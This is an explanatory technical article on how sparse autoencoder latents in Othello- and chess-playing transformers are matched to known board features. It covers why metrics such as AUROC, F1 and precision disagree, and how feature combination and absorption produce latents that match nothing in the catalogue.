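# Scoring sparse autoencoder latents that match no known feature in board-game and other partly understood models

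## Sparse autoencoders, game-playing models and the list of known features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called latents, drawn from a learned dictionary of several thousand. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for something a person can name, such as a topic or a knight on a particular square. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has a list of what the model represents. For a model trained on chess or Othello, researchers can write at least part of the list, because the rules of the game determine the position after every move. Autoencoders trained on these models do learn latents that track single facts about the board, but they also learn many that match nothing on the list, and it is unclear what those are.

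### Storing more features than dimensions

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words, characters or, in a game, moves). At each token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats this vector as a sum of features. Each feature has its own direction, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the vector extends along that direction. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that tolerates some interference between features can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other.

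*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Take two independent features, each on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0), and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second. This decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero. It recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when each feature is on 5% of the time. A purely linear decoder recovers half the variance, however rare the features are. A linear test can therefore give a poor score to information that is almost perfectly recoverable.

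Superposition would also explain why single neurons make poor units of study: many of them respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the underlying directions instead. In its standard form it computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where x is the activation vector, E the encoder, D the decoder, and b and c learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so z is a list of latent activations, most of them zero. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ whenever it fires. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

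‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent activations, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Either way, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. For instance, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of autoencoder on an Othello model, each with 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions, at an L0 of roughly 220.

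This loss has no term for knights, discs or anything else a person would call a feature. Training keeps a latent if it helps to reconstruct x with few active latents, and whether that latent is also a feature of the model has to be tested. The same is true of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one of the model's sublayers from its input, so their latents describe a step of computation instead of a stored state.

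### Between planted data and language

The cleanest test uses artificial activations instead of a trained model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates them from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Because the list of planted directions is complete, a latent that matches none of them cannot be a real feature missing from the list. These tests also show that autoencoders can reconstruct the data well and still miss most of the planted directions. The weakness is that the list describes only the artificial data. As Shi and colleagues point out, applying a result to a trained network requires checking that the network's features are distributed like the planted ones, and the network's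 features are unknown.

Ordinary language models have no comparable list of known features, so researchers use proxies, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations or how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires. These proxies are weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such measures.

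Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, proposed game-playing models as a middle case between planted data and language models. A game-playing model learns its own internal representation, as a language model does, but a short program can compute properties of the game exactly. Researchers can use these properties as a list of known features, though the list is missing an unknown number of the features the model has learned.

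### Two models that learned a board from lists of moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change hands many times in a game, but the list of moves does not show when. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on such lists. Their OthelloGPT has 8 layers and 512 dimensions, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Its top prediction is illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the error on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. The model is less reliable over whole games. When Cao and colleagues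 had it generate 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout.

The chess model comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). It has the same number of layers and dimensions, but it was trained on 16 million human games from the public Lichess database, which it processes one character at a time in standard chess notation. It plays legal moves 99.6% of the time and wins 46% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Because people played these games to win, there is more to represent than which moves are legal, such as tactics and the players' skill.

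The standard way to test whether either model keeps track of the board is with a linear probe. A researcher collects activations, labels each with the true content of a square, and fits a single matrix of weights that predicts the label from the activation vector. The probe is too simple to compute the position itself, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already computed it.

Li and colleagues used linear probes on OthelloGPT to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the error rate never fell below 20%. A nonlinear probe reduced it to 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The chess model follows the same convention. Karvonen's probe classifies 99.1%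 of its squares correctly, against 75.0% for a probe on the same architecture with random weights.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the board, but not that the model uses it. To test whether OthelloGPT does, Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations along the probe's directions to change the owner of one disc, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The average number of wrong predictions was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Karvonen erased a chess piece in the same way, and the share of moves legal on the altered board rose from 41% to about 90%. OthelloGPT also seems to have only one such linear record of the board. When Singh, Wen and colleagues (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5, a newly trained probe did no better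 than guessing among three options. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found the board layout in all of them, so the result is not limited to one architecture.

### Comparing one latent with one fact

Suppose the player to move has a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 chess positions. A latent fires in 100 of the 1,000, and 95 of those have the knight on f3.

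Precision is the fraction of firings that are correct, here 95/100 = 0.95. Recall is the fraction of true cases on which the latent fires, here 95/200 = 0.475. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a latent needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also uses the strength of the activations, and it needs no threshold for what counts as firing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen position with the knight gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen position without it, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. If the five false firings in the example are all weaker than the 95 true ones, the AUROC is still only about 0.74, because the latent does not fire on the other 105 positions with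 the knight.

The same latent scores 0.95, 0.63 or 0.74 as a knight detector, so whether it counts as one depends on the metric and threshold used.

### Facts about the game and features of the model

The phrase "known feature" is used both for a fact about the game and for something the model represents and its later layers use. Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property, which is a fact about the game, as a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1, without reference to any model. Their catalogue has 768 such properties for the pieces on a chessboard and 128 for the discs in Othello, plus a set of strategic chess concepts such as forks and pins. Interpretability researchers want to know what the model represents and uses, but they use facts about the game as a stand-in because they can list those at will.

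Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The claim that some decoder can read the feature off the activations ranks near the bottom, and the claim that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the expected route ranks well above it. Both claims have good support for the contents of individual squares in both models, so that part of the catalogue is reliable.

The strategic part of the list is less certain. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the chess model, F1 fell below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 kinds of property they tested, including forks at 0.68 and pins at 0.67. If an autoencoder has no latent for pins, it may have missed the feature, or the model may not represent pins at all. The low probe score does not settle which, because a linear decoder can do badly on information that is present, as the two-feature example shows. Karvonen and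 colleagues leave open whether the model represents these concepts in some other form. High scores can also mislead. Probes on a chess model with random weights reach an F1 of 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with patterns in the notation.

The catalogue also has gaps. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions, but the Othello catalogue lists only which discs are on which squares. The chess model estimates the players' skill, which no function of the board could express. The catalogue can also miss a feature because of how it is worded. A latent for "my disc on D3" would have looked like noise when checked against a list of black and white discs, because the colour that counts as "mine" switches every turn.

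Using the catalogue assumes that facts such as "my disc on D3" are the units in which the model stores the board. These facts can be read from the model, but it may not store them as separate units. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) read OthelloGPT's board with one vector for each square and one for each possible content (mine, the opponent's, empty), joined by a shared map. An ordinary probe learns every combination separately. In a comparison by Cao and colleagues, a probe of the shared kind reached 99.2% accuracy with 58% of the parameters of an ordinary probe, which reached 99.4%.

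An unmatched latent is one that passes the chosen test for no property in the catalogue. Some are expected simply because the dictionary has many more latents than the catalogue has properties. If each of the 128 Othello properties matched exactly one latent in a dictionary of 8,192, 8,064 would be left over. An unmatched latent might represent a combination of listed properties, firing, for example, when five particular squares all hold one player's discs. It might represent an unlisted feature, which the model uses but nobody wrote down. Or it might be an artefact of the autoencoder's training that reflects no feature of the model. The first two possibilities can overlap, because a model may itself treat a common pattern of discs as one thing. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target, so a dictionary can disagree with the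 list of features and still describe the model correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced two scores for comparing autoencoders, coverage and board reconstruction, which both measure how well the latents capture a list of known features. Neither score takes into account what else a latent does, so a latent that tracks a real feature missing from the list counts the same as one that is an artifact of training.

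## How a latent comes to be counted as unmatched

Researchers have compared latents with the catalogue using four tests, based on AUROC, F1, precision and the angle between directions. The same latent can count as matched under one test and unmatched under another.

For example, suppose a latent in an Othello autoencoder fires on 2% of positions, and only when the five squares from F2 to F6 all hold white discs. Suppose F4 is white in 40% of positions, and it is always White's turn, so "white" and "mine" mean the same thing. The numbers are made up, but researchers have found a latent for this line of discs in a real autoencoder.

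### One latent under four tests

Under the AUROC test, a latent matches a property such as "F4 is white" if its AUROC for that property is above 0.9. The line latent fires on 2% of all positions, which is 5% of the positions where F4 is white (0.02/0.40), and it never fires when F4 is not white. If each position where F4 is white is paired with each position where it is not, the latent ranks 5% of the pairs correctly and ties on the other 95%. Its AUROC is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, barely above chance.

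By the same arithmetic, a latent with recall r cannot have an AUROC above (1 + r)/2, because it does not activate on the remaining true cases. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore requires a recall of more than 0.8, however precise the latent is. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used cut-offs of 0.7 for the contents of a square and 0.8 for whether a disc is safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. These correspond to minimum recalls of 0.4 and 0.6.

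AUROC penalizes false alarms much less. If a property holds in 5% of positions, and a latent fires equally strongly on all of those and on 10% of the rest, the latent's AUROC is 0.95, but only about a third of its firings are correct.

The F1 test is the basis of coverage, one of the two scores that Karvonen and colleagues introduced. They treat a latent as "on" when its activation is above some fraction t of the highest value it ever reaches:

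φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · fᵢᵐᵃˣ, and 0 otherwise

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i on input x. Coverage takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property g, and averages over the catalogue G:

coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max_t max_i F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

The formula as written allows a different threshold t for each property. Karvonen and colleagues describe trying t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and keeping the best coverage score.

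For "F4 is white", the line latent has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.10. A latent that fired on every position would carry no information about F4 but would score higher, with a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.57.

Coverage scores each property but does not classify latents, so using it to call a latent unmatched also requires an F1 cut-off. A latent that is not the best for any property has no effect on the score. The same is true in *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2 that uses AUROC instead of F1. It selects dictionaries by the scores of the best latent for each of 93 chess concepts, so at most 93 of the 16,384 latents affect how a dictionary is judged.

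The precision test is the basis of board reconstruction, the other score from Karvonen and colleagues. Their reasoning is that a good latent may stand for a common configuration of pieces, in which case it should be right about every piece in the configuration but will miss most other positions where those pieces appear. They therefore match a latent to every property for which its precision is at least 0.95 on a set of 1,000 games, and ignore recall. They then use the matches to predict the board in 1,000 other games:

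prediction for g = 1 if any latent matched to g is on, and 0 otherwise

The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, averaged over positions. The line latent has a precision of 1.0 for each square from F2 to F6, so it matches five properties.

A latent that rarely fires can pass this test by luck. One that fires on a single position has a precision of 1.0 for every property of that position. When Cao and colleagues reran the metric, they required a latent to predict a property on at least 10 positions. This is a weak safeguard if those positions come from the same game, because consecutive positions share most of their discs.

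The last test compares directions instead of firings. It measures the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and a linear probe's direction for a property, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the probe directions for the five white squares are mutually perpendicular and the line latent's direction is an equal mix of them, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For comparison, Cao and colleagues put the typical value for two random directions in 512 dimensions at 0.035.

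There is no agreed cut-off for cosine similarity. Du and colleagues used 0.2 when they compared OthelloGPT's own neurons with probe directions. At that cut-off, a latent that mixed 24 squares equally would match all 24. Cosine similarity also ignores a latent's offset, which affects when it fires, so two latents with the same direction can fire on very different sets of positions.

| Test | Cut-off | Line latent's score for "F4 is white" | Result |
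|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | above 0.9 | 0.53 | unmatched |
| F1 | none fixed | 0.10 | unmatched at any reasonable cut-off |
| Precision | at least 0.95 | 1.0 | matched, along with F2, F3, F5 and F6 |
| Cosine similarity | none agreed | 0.45 | depends on the cut-off |

### Nine matched latents out of 1,024

In 2024, researchers applied the AUROC test to an autoencoder with 1,024 latents, using layer 6 activations from a version of OthelloGPT they had trained on 640,000 games. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, the player's or the opponent's, which gives 192 properties. Linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 of these, all except the 12 for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. The researchers chose 0.9 as the cut-off for latents because nearly all the probes passed it, though they called the choice semi-arbitrary.

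Latents passed for only nine of the 180 properties, and all nine concerned whether a square was empty. The best latent for who owned a disc had an AUROC of 0.86, for a corner square, where discs never flip. The best ownership latent for any other square had an AUROC of 0.83.

The headline result was that latents matched nine of the 180 properties. Nine latents passed the test and 1,015 did not, so about 99% were unmatched. Using earlier layers, and separate weights for the encoder and decoder, raised the number of properties found to 33. If one latent matched each property, about 97% of latents were still unmatched. A follow-up experiment at layer 3 tried other ways of enforcing sparsity, and the best of them found 45 properties, compared with 29 for the standard penalty.

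The original experiment used a weaker version of OthelloGPT, with a 5% error rate on legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the model Li and colleagues trained. However, another group reported very similar results at layer 6 of the Li model, so the weaker model is probably not the main reason so few latents matched.

In this experiment, the researchers found the latent for the line of white discs by hand, while looking at latents whose directions were close to a probe direction but whose AUROC was poor. Its activations fell into two distinct groups that did not correspond to the contents of any one square. In the positions where it fired most strongly, F2 to F6 were all white. It also fired, more weakly, when the neighbouring line, E2 to E6, was all white.

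They found several latents with this two-group pattern but could not examine most of the dictionary. Patterns on an Othello board are hard to see by eye, so they generally had to write a program to test each guess about what a latent meant. The 99% is the share of latents that do not track a single square, and an unknown number of these may have some other clear meaning.

The legal-move results show the opposite error, a misleading match. Several latents scored fairly well as detectors of whether a move to a particular square was legal, but their activations showed that they were detecting whether the square was empty, which is necessary for a legal move and often coincides with one.

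### The gap between coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations from layer 6. These are the best scores for the contents of squares:

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, for comparison | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The low coverage means that even the best single latent for a property is usually a mediocre detector of it. Precise latents together still recover most of the board, as the high board reconstruction shows. Both results are possible if each property is spread over many latents that seldom fire but are nearly always correct when they do. For example, if 20 latents each fired on a different 5% of the positions where F4 is white, and on no other positions, each would have an F1 of about 0.10, but together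 they would identify every case.

Many latents that are unmatched under the AUROC or F1 test must therefore be matched under the precision test. The 99% figure from the 2024 experiment would probably have been much lower with the precision test.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents for configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. But a latent can also be precise and rarely fire because it tracks a narrower version of one listed property. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* describes several such latents, including one that fires on checks from a knight, another that fires on checks from a rook or queen to the side of the king, and a third that seems to respond mainly to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left. Each would have high precision and low recall for "the king is in check", provided it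 seldom fired otherwise. We therefore can't use the gap between the two scores to tell these latents from latents for configurations of pieces.

A test that matches each property to a group of latents would give credit to both kinds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed one for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. It builds a group by repeatedly adding the latent that best fits the cases the group still misses, and stops when the group's F1 no longer improves. All 20 latents in the F4 example could then count as matched. Group scores rise with dictionary size, even for an untrained autoencoder, because there are more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

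The gap between coverage and board reconstruction in Othello may also be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation code leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 properties. Only 128 properties can contribute, so coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the average best F1 over the 128 properties is about 0.78. The gap would then be 0.17 instead of 0.43, and single latents would track squares considerably better than the published score suggests.

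A precision test is sometimes harder to pass than an F1 test. For the chess property "the player to move can give check", coverage is 0.54 but board reconstruction is 0.27, because few latents reach a precision of 0.95. The best latent for this property could pass a lenient F1 test and fail the precision test. Its F1 is also weak evidence of a match, since an autoencoder trained on a chess model with random weights scores 0.52.

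### Activation thresholds and what the catalogue leaves out

The result also depends on how strongly a latent must fire to count as on. For example, when latent 172 in one of the chess autoencoders fires at all, White has a knight on f3 98% of the time and Black has a bishop on g4 79% of the time. Above 20% of the latent's maximum activation, the knight is always there, and above 50%, the bishop is there 98% of the time. If a match requires a precision of 0.95, the latent therefore matches one property at a threshold of zero and two at a threshold of 50%.

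A black bishop on g4 often pins a knight on f3 to White's queen, so latent 172 might represent that pin instead of two separate pieces. The catalogue would not reveal this, because its pin property covers only pins to the king.

Raising the threshold usually increases a latent's precision and never raises its recall. Under the precision test, a higher threshold tends to turn unmatched latents into matched ones, as long as they still fire often enough to measure. Under the F1 test, the loss of recall eventually turns matched latents into unmatched ones. Karvonen and colleagues usually got their best coverage at thresholds of 0, 10% or 20%.

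The threshold matters for the real line latent too. Because the latent fires weakly for the line from E2 to E6, its precision for "F4 is white" may be below 1.0 when every firing counts. A threshold high enough to exclude the weak firings would bring the latent closer to the invented example.

What is left out of the catalogue can have just as large an effect. Karvonen and colleagues do not count chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. An autoencoder trained on layer 1, where probes find very little information about the board, has a board reconstruction score of 0.01 under this rule and 0.52 when starting squares are included. Early in a game most pieces have not moved, so a latent that only tracks how far the game has gone can predict where many of them are. That latent would match many properties if starting squares counted, but might otherwise match none.

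Empty squares are another example. The 2024 experiment's list includes them, but Karvonen and colleagues do not score them. The nine latents that matched in 2024 all tracked whether a square was empty, so none would match a property of its own square under the later catalogue.

### Published figures for the unmatched share

Karvonen and colleagues could have reported the unmatched share, because board reconstruction requires checking every latent against every property. A small table in their conference slides explaining the method lists the properties that each latent predicts precisely, and the entry for one latent is "None". Neither the slides nor the paper reports how many real latents predict no property precisely. Cao and colleagues and Du and colleagues do not report this number for their autoencoders either.

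The closest thing to a published figure comes from Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis on a six-layer model of Othello on a 6-by-6 board. Zhang trained an autoencoder and a transcoder for each layer, each with 8,192 latents. For every latent that fired often enough to analyse, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about roughly 700 properties of the game, to predict when the latent fires. The thesis reports how many latents have a tree with an F1 above each of three cut-offs. Adding up the layers gives the share that fail:

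| F1 cut-off | Autoencoder latents that fail (of 6,913) | Transcoder latents that fail (of 5,725) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 62% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 93% |

Depending on the cut-off, between a third and nearly all of the transcoder latents count as unmatched. The totals also depend heavily on the last layer, which has more than half of the latents. At a cut-off of 0.90, 57% of the autoencoder latents in the last layer are unmatched, compared with 36% in the third layer.

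These figures are not directly comparable with the 99% from the 2024 experiment. A decision tree can combine several properties, so a latent for a line of five white discs could pass. If each latent were allowed only one property, at the same F1 cut-off, the share that fail should be at least as high.

A second analysis in the thesis gives lower figures. Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. For 20.0% of autoencoder latents and 13.1% of transcoder latents, neither method had an F1 above 0.9. The extra trees do not account for the difference from the table, because single trees alone exceed 0.9 for at least 70% of the autoencoder latents in this analysis, compared with 50% in the first. Zhang does not explain this discrepancy.

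Both sets of figures may also be too low, because Zhang used equal numbers of positions where the latent fires and where it does not. Suppose a tree classifies 99% of each kind correctly. Its F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the latent fires on only 2% of positions in ordinary play, about a third of the tree's positive predictions there would be wrong, and its F1 would be about 0.80.

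## Latents that combine several known properties

A latent for a line of five white discs fails most tests that compare it with single squares, although the catalogue lists all five squares. OthelloGPT may compute the line and store it as a separate feature, in which case the autoencoder has found a feature the model really has. Or the model may store only the five squares, and the autoencoder may have joined them into one latent during training because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for five.

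### Why one joint latent costs less

Suppose a model stores two features as perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. When both features are present with size 1, the activation vector is x = f₁ + f₂.

With a separate latent for each feature, both latents have an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single joint latent points along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, because its decoder direction must also have length 1. It reproduces x with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct x perfectly, so the joint latent has the lower loss.

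With n features instead of two, the separate latents cost n and the joint latent costs √n:

| Features present together | L1, separate latents | L1, joint latent | L0, separate latents | L0, joint latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 5 | 1 |

Decoder directions are constrained to length 1 because training could otherwise make them longer and the activations smaller, which would reduce the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations have no L1 penalty, but they still benefit from joint latents. A joint latent for five features takes up one of the k places instead of five, which leaves four places for reducing the error elsewhere.

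This derivation does not depend on how the model uses the two features. Even if they played unrelated roles in the model's computation, a joint latent would still reduce the sparsity penalty whenever they occur together.

### When the saving is too small

If the two features also occur separately, the dictionary still needs a latent for each, so the joint latent takes up an extra slot. Whether it is worth including depends on what other latent could fill that slot.

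With λ = 0.1, a feature of size 1 that has no latent adds 1 to the squared error whenever it is present, and giving it a latent reduces the loss on those inputs by about 0.90. If two features already have their own latents, adding a joint one reduces the loss by only about 0.06 when both are present. The pair would have to occur about 16 times as often as the missing feature for the joint latent to reduce the total loss more.

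The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three colours and three shapes need six separate latents or nine joint ones, such as one for "blue square". Five Othello squares with three possible contents each would need 15 separate latents or 243 joint ones. Most combinations are rare if the parts are independent. Five independent features that are each present on 5% of inputs occur together about once in 3.2 million inputs.

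These limits are weaker in Othello. An autoencoder with 8,192 latents has room for every square and thousands of combinations. The squares are also far from independent, because every move turns a line of trapped discs to one colour. In a discussion of the 2024 experiment that matched only nine latents, one researcher suggested that long runs of one colour might be common enough for latents that represent whole runs to give a lower loss. If so, training on different games might change the result much more than adjusting the autoencoder's training.

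### Evidence from a four-feature toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for joint latents in data whose features they had chosen. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features, and the four possible pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It put x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations.

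When the two features in an input always had the same size, most latents represented pairs, such as x₂ with y₁. At one setting, only one of five autoencoders found any of the original features. Changing the learning rate or λ did not solve the problem. Penalizing latents that were not perpendicular to each other also failed, because the pair directions are just as perpendicular as the original ones.

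Other researchers objected in the comments on the post that this was the right answer. If the two sizes are always equal, every activation vector lies on a diagonal between the axes. The autoencoder receives only these vectors, and nothing in them shows that they were built from features along the axes. Anders accepted the criticism for this dataset.

In a second dataset the two sizes varied independently, so the activations filled a square instead of lying on its diagonals. The autoencoders learned pairs even more consistently. Pairs still give a slightly lower L1 norm here. If each size is uniform between 0 and 1, the L1 norm averages 1.00 for latents along the axes and 0.94 for latents along the diagonals, a reduction of 6%, compared with 29% when the sizes are equal.

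Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders found the original features, but many still did not. The penalty is unlikely to explain these failures because, assuming the same range of sizes, it would average about 0.63 for latents along the axes, which match the original features, and about 0.77 for latents along the diagonals. Training probably got stuck in a poor solution. One commenter had already noticed that many of the autoencoders had not reached the best solution for their loss, and suspected that the small number of dimensions was the cause.

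The toy model is good evidence that autoencoders can learn pairs of features, but weak evidence about how often this happens in large models. Anders and colleagues expected it to happen less with more features in each set, because each pair would then be much rarer than the features in it.

### Absorption: latents for "A but not B"

A latent for a combination can also affect when other latents fire. Whenever F2 to F6 are all white, F4 is white, so a latent for the line and a latent for F4 would both be expected to fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of hierarchy, in which a specific feature never occurs without a more general one.

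Let g be the direction of the general feature and s the direction of the specific one, perpendicular and of length 1. Inputs contain either g alone or g + s. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose behaviour depends on a number δ between 0 and 1:

| | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | g | s + δg |
| Activation on g | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on g + s | 1 − δ | 1 |

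On the input g + s, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + s + δg, which equals g + s for every value of δ. The L1 penalty on that input is 2 − δ, so increasing δ to 1 lowers the training loss. At δ = 1, the general latent fires only when the general feature is present without the specific one, and the specific latent supplies both directions when both features are present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

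In the proof, the specific latent's decoder vector can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, its activation has to rise to √(1 + δ²), and the two latents' activations sum to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as δ goes from 0 to 1. Full absorption therefore lowers it by 0.59 instead of 1, the same reduction as combining two features in one latent.

To test the prediction, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, without changing how often either occurred. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present,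 and the rarer feature's latent combined both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

Absorption of this size can change the result of a match test. The general latent now fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall is 0.8. Its precision is still 1.0, but its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and it fails a test that requires a score above 0.9. If the specific feature is also missing from the catalogue, both latents count as unmatched, even though the general feature is in the catalogue and unchanged in the data.

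The common feature's latent can fire more weakly even when the features do not form a perfect hierarchy. When the rarer feature occurred with the common one only 95% of the time, the common feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both. In another test, the features formed a perfect hierarchy but the common feature varied in size. Its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had size 1, and not at all when the common feature's size fell to 0.75. A match test that ignored activations below 30% of the maximum would count 0.22 as a miss, but not 0.67.

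In the invented Othello example from the previous section, F4 is white in 40% of positions and the line from F2 to F6 is white in 2%. If a latent for the line fully absorbed F4, the F4 latent would lose one in twenty of its true cases and still match easily. If four such latents absorbed F4 in non-overlapping sets of positions, the F4 latent's AUROC would fall to 0.9. With 20, it would never fire. Absorption can therefore also leave a dictionary with no good single detector for F4.

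### Absorption and splitting in language models

Chanin and colleagues tested language models for absorption using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, one latent seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent.

The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires on the word "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. When the researchers removed only the part of the latent outside the S direction, there was no significant effect, so the latent had influenced the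 spelling through the S direction it had absorbed.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including some that keep only the k largest activations. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not fire at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect.

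Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which several latents divide a general feature between them in a regular way. In one dictionary, one latent fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues detected splits with k-sparse probes (linear probes limited to k latents), counting a split when adding one more latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. The chess latents for checks from different pieces look like splits too. A split is easy to describe once someone has found the parts, but absorption can leave gaps that look arbitrary, as in a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short'".

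### What larger dictionaries add

If autoencoders use spare latents to represent combinations of properties, larger dictionaries should contain more of these combinations. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

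Testing every possible exchange would take too long, so they compared decoder directions as a shortcut. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In one dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with the dictionary half its size. The other 879, or 57%, overlapped with latents in the smaller one.

Splitting explains part of the overlap, but some latents in the larger dictionary were similar to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combined features that the smaller dictionary represented separately. As the dictionary size increased from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, the average number of active latents stayed at about 43 while the reconstruction error fell by 40%, so each active latent was on average more informative.

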